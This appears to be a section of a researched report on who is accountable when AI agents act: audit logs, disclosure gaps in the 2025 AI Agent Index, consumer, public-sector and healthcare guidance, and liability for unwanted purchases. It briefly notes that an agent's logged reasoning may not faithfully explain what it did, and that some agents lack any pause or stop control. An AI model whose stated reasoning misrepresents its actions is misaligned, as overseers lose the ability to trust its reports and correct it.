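If the agent had its own identity, its actions wouldn't appear in a hospital's log under the name of the clerk whose login it used. The details of the approval matter most in a dispute about money. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) advises companies that a voice prompt or a ticked box isn't enough, and that the record should establish what the customer reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions.

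Many agents also log the reasoning that the model wrote before acting. This can help locate a mistake, but IMDA warns that it may not faithfully explain what the agent did. The tool calls and their results are better evidence. IMDA also wants logs of failures to be impossible to delete. That protects investigations but conflicts with privacy, since details that someone deletes from an agent's memory could remain in the log. A deployer therefore needs to restrict who can read the log and decide how long to keep it.

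### What developers disclose

Buyers can't always find out what records and controls an agent offers. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Perplexity's Comet. They used public material to fill in 45 fields for each agent, then invited the developers to correct them. Developers sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

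The researchers checked eight safety fields for each of the 30 agents, 240 in all, and found no public information for 135 of them. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card that covered the agent and not just its underlying model.

Disclosure about supervision was also uneven. Ten agents provided detailed records of their actions, and six showed only summaries of their reasoning. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that could act on their own had none. Users of two browser agents, Comet and Browser Use, could not easily step in once a task had begun.

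Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so a blank field may mean that a safeguard exists but the developer hasn't described it. The Index covers products available at the end of 2025, and some have changed since. Its list of eight agents with known security incidents or concerns is also a poor guide to which agents are most dangerous, because problems are more likely to become public when a company looks for and reports them. The list includes Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

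### Official guidance and professional rules

Governments have begun to publish guidance on agents, and the documents agree that people and organizations remain responsible. The most direct guidance comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's conduct just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses refunds, the shop can't tell customers to take it up with the software company. The shop should have someone check the agent's decisions regularly and correct problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

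Guidance for public bodies is similar. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* requires agencies to assign human accountability for decisions resulting from agents. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises considering an agent only when accountability and the limits of its decisions are clear. IMDA explains in more detail how to divide responsibility within an organization. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report faults. Contracts should specify what outside suppliers are responsible for. This division is useful, but an organization could also use it to blame an employee who mistakenly approved the hundredth request of the day. Judging by the testers' 13.6%, the fault would often lie with whoever designed the approval process.

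Healthcare adds two sets of rules. Medical-device law controls which products companies may sell for purposes such as diagnosis and treatment. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An agent that renews prescriptions without a clinician would have difficulty meeting that condition. Licensing law controls who may make clinical decisions, and Utah waived this second set of rules for Doctronic. Neither permission to sell a product nor a licensing waiver by itself determines who compensates an injured patient.

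A clinician can also be at fault for how they use an agent. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group chaired by a senior judge, published a statement on liability for AI under English law. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have.

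### Who pays for a wrong purchase

In the United States, who bears the loss from an agent's unwanted purchase depends on how the agent paid. If a consumer gives an agent their bank credentials, the law presumes that the agent's transfers are authorized, even when they go beyond what the consumer wanted. Goodwin explains that the consumer generally bears the loss unless they had told the bank that the agent no longer had permission or the bank had broken its own security procedures. Credit cards offer more protection because a cardholder can dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice, the merchant then usually loses the money.

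The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets users reverse some purchases. Every US state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that users can reverse a transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. Developers therefore have a legal reason to show a confirmation screen, though users may approve it without reading it.

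Disputes between users and the companies that provide their agents are the least settled. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books flights that meet every condition the user set but leave only an hour between them to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never mentioned connection times but could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable. The provider could reply that the agent followed its instructions. A court would have to examine what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Visa now requires providers of agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records, but following Visa's rules doesn't protect a provider from a customer's claim.

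### Whether existing law is enough

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks English law can already handle most of these cases. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes the taskforce's description of a "well-developed flexible common law system" that has absorbed disruptive technologies before. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that the taskforce considers developers more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input. That seems sensible, since a user who had no chance to step in is harder to blame. But Legal IT Insider reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee. An injured person may therefore have a better claim against the company that built the agent than against the company that trained its model.

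Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues argue in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that laws written for human decisions may not suit payments that agents make. The US Consumer Bankers Association concluded after a symposium that the payment rules have "an uncertain application" to agents. Goodwin, by contrast, considers the division of risk between banks and their customers clear enough. Neither the association nor Goodwin is neutral, because banks have an interest in certainty about when they must refund a customer, and Goodwin advises many of the payment companies involved.

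Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. As the taskforce argues, courts can probably apply existing ideas such as negligence and authority to an agent's mistakes. But a ruling on one case can take years, and a person whose agent wasted $40 is unlikely to sue. For small purchases, new rules on refunds and on who has to prove what the user authorized would probably help more than a general law on AI liability.
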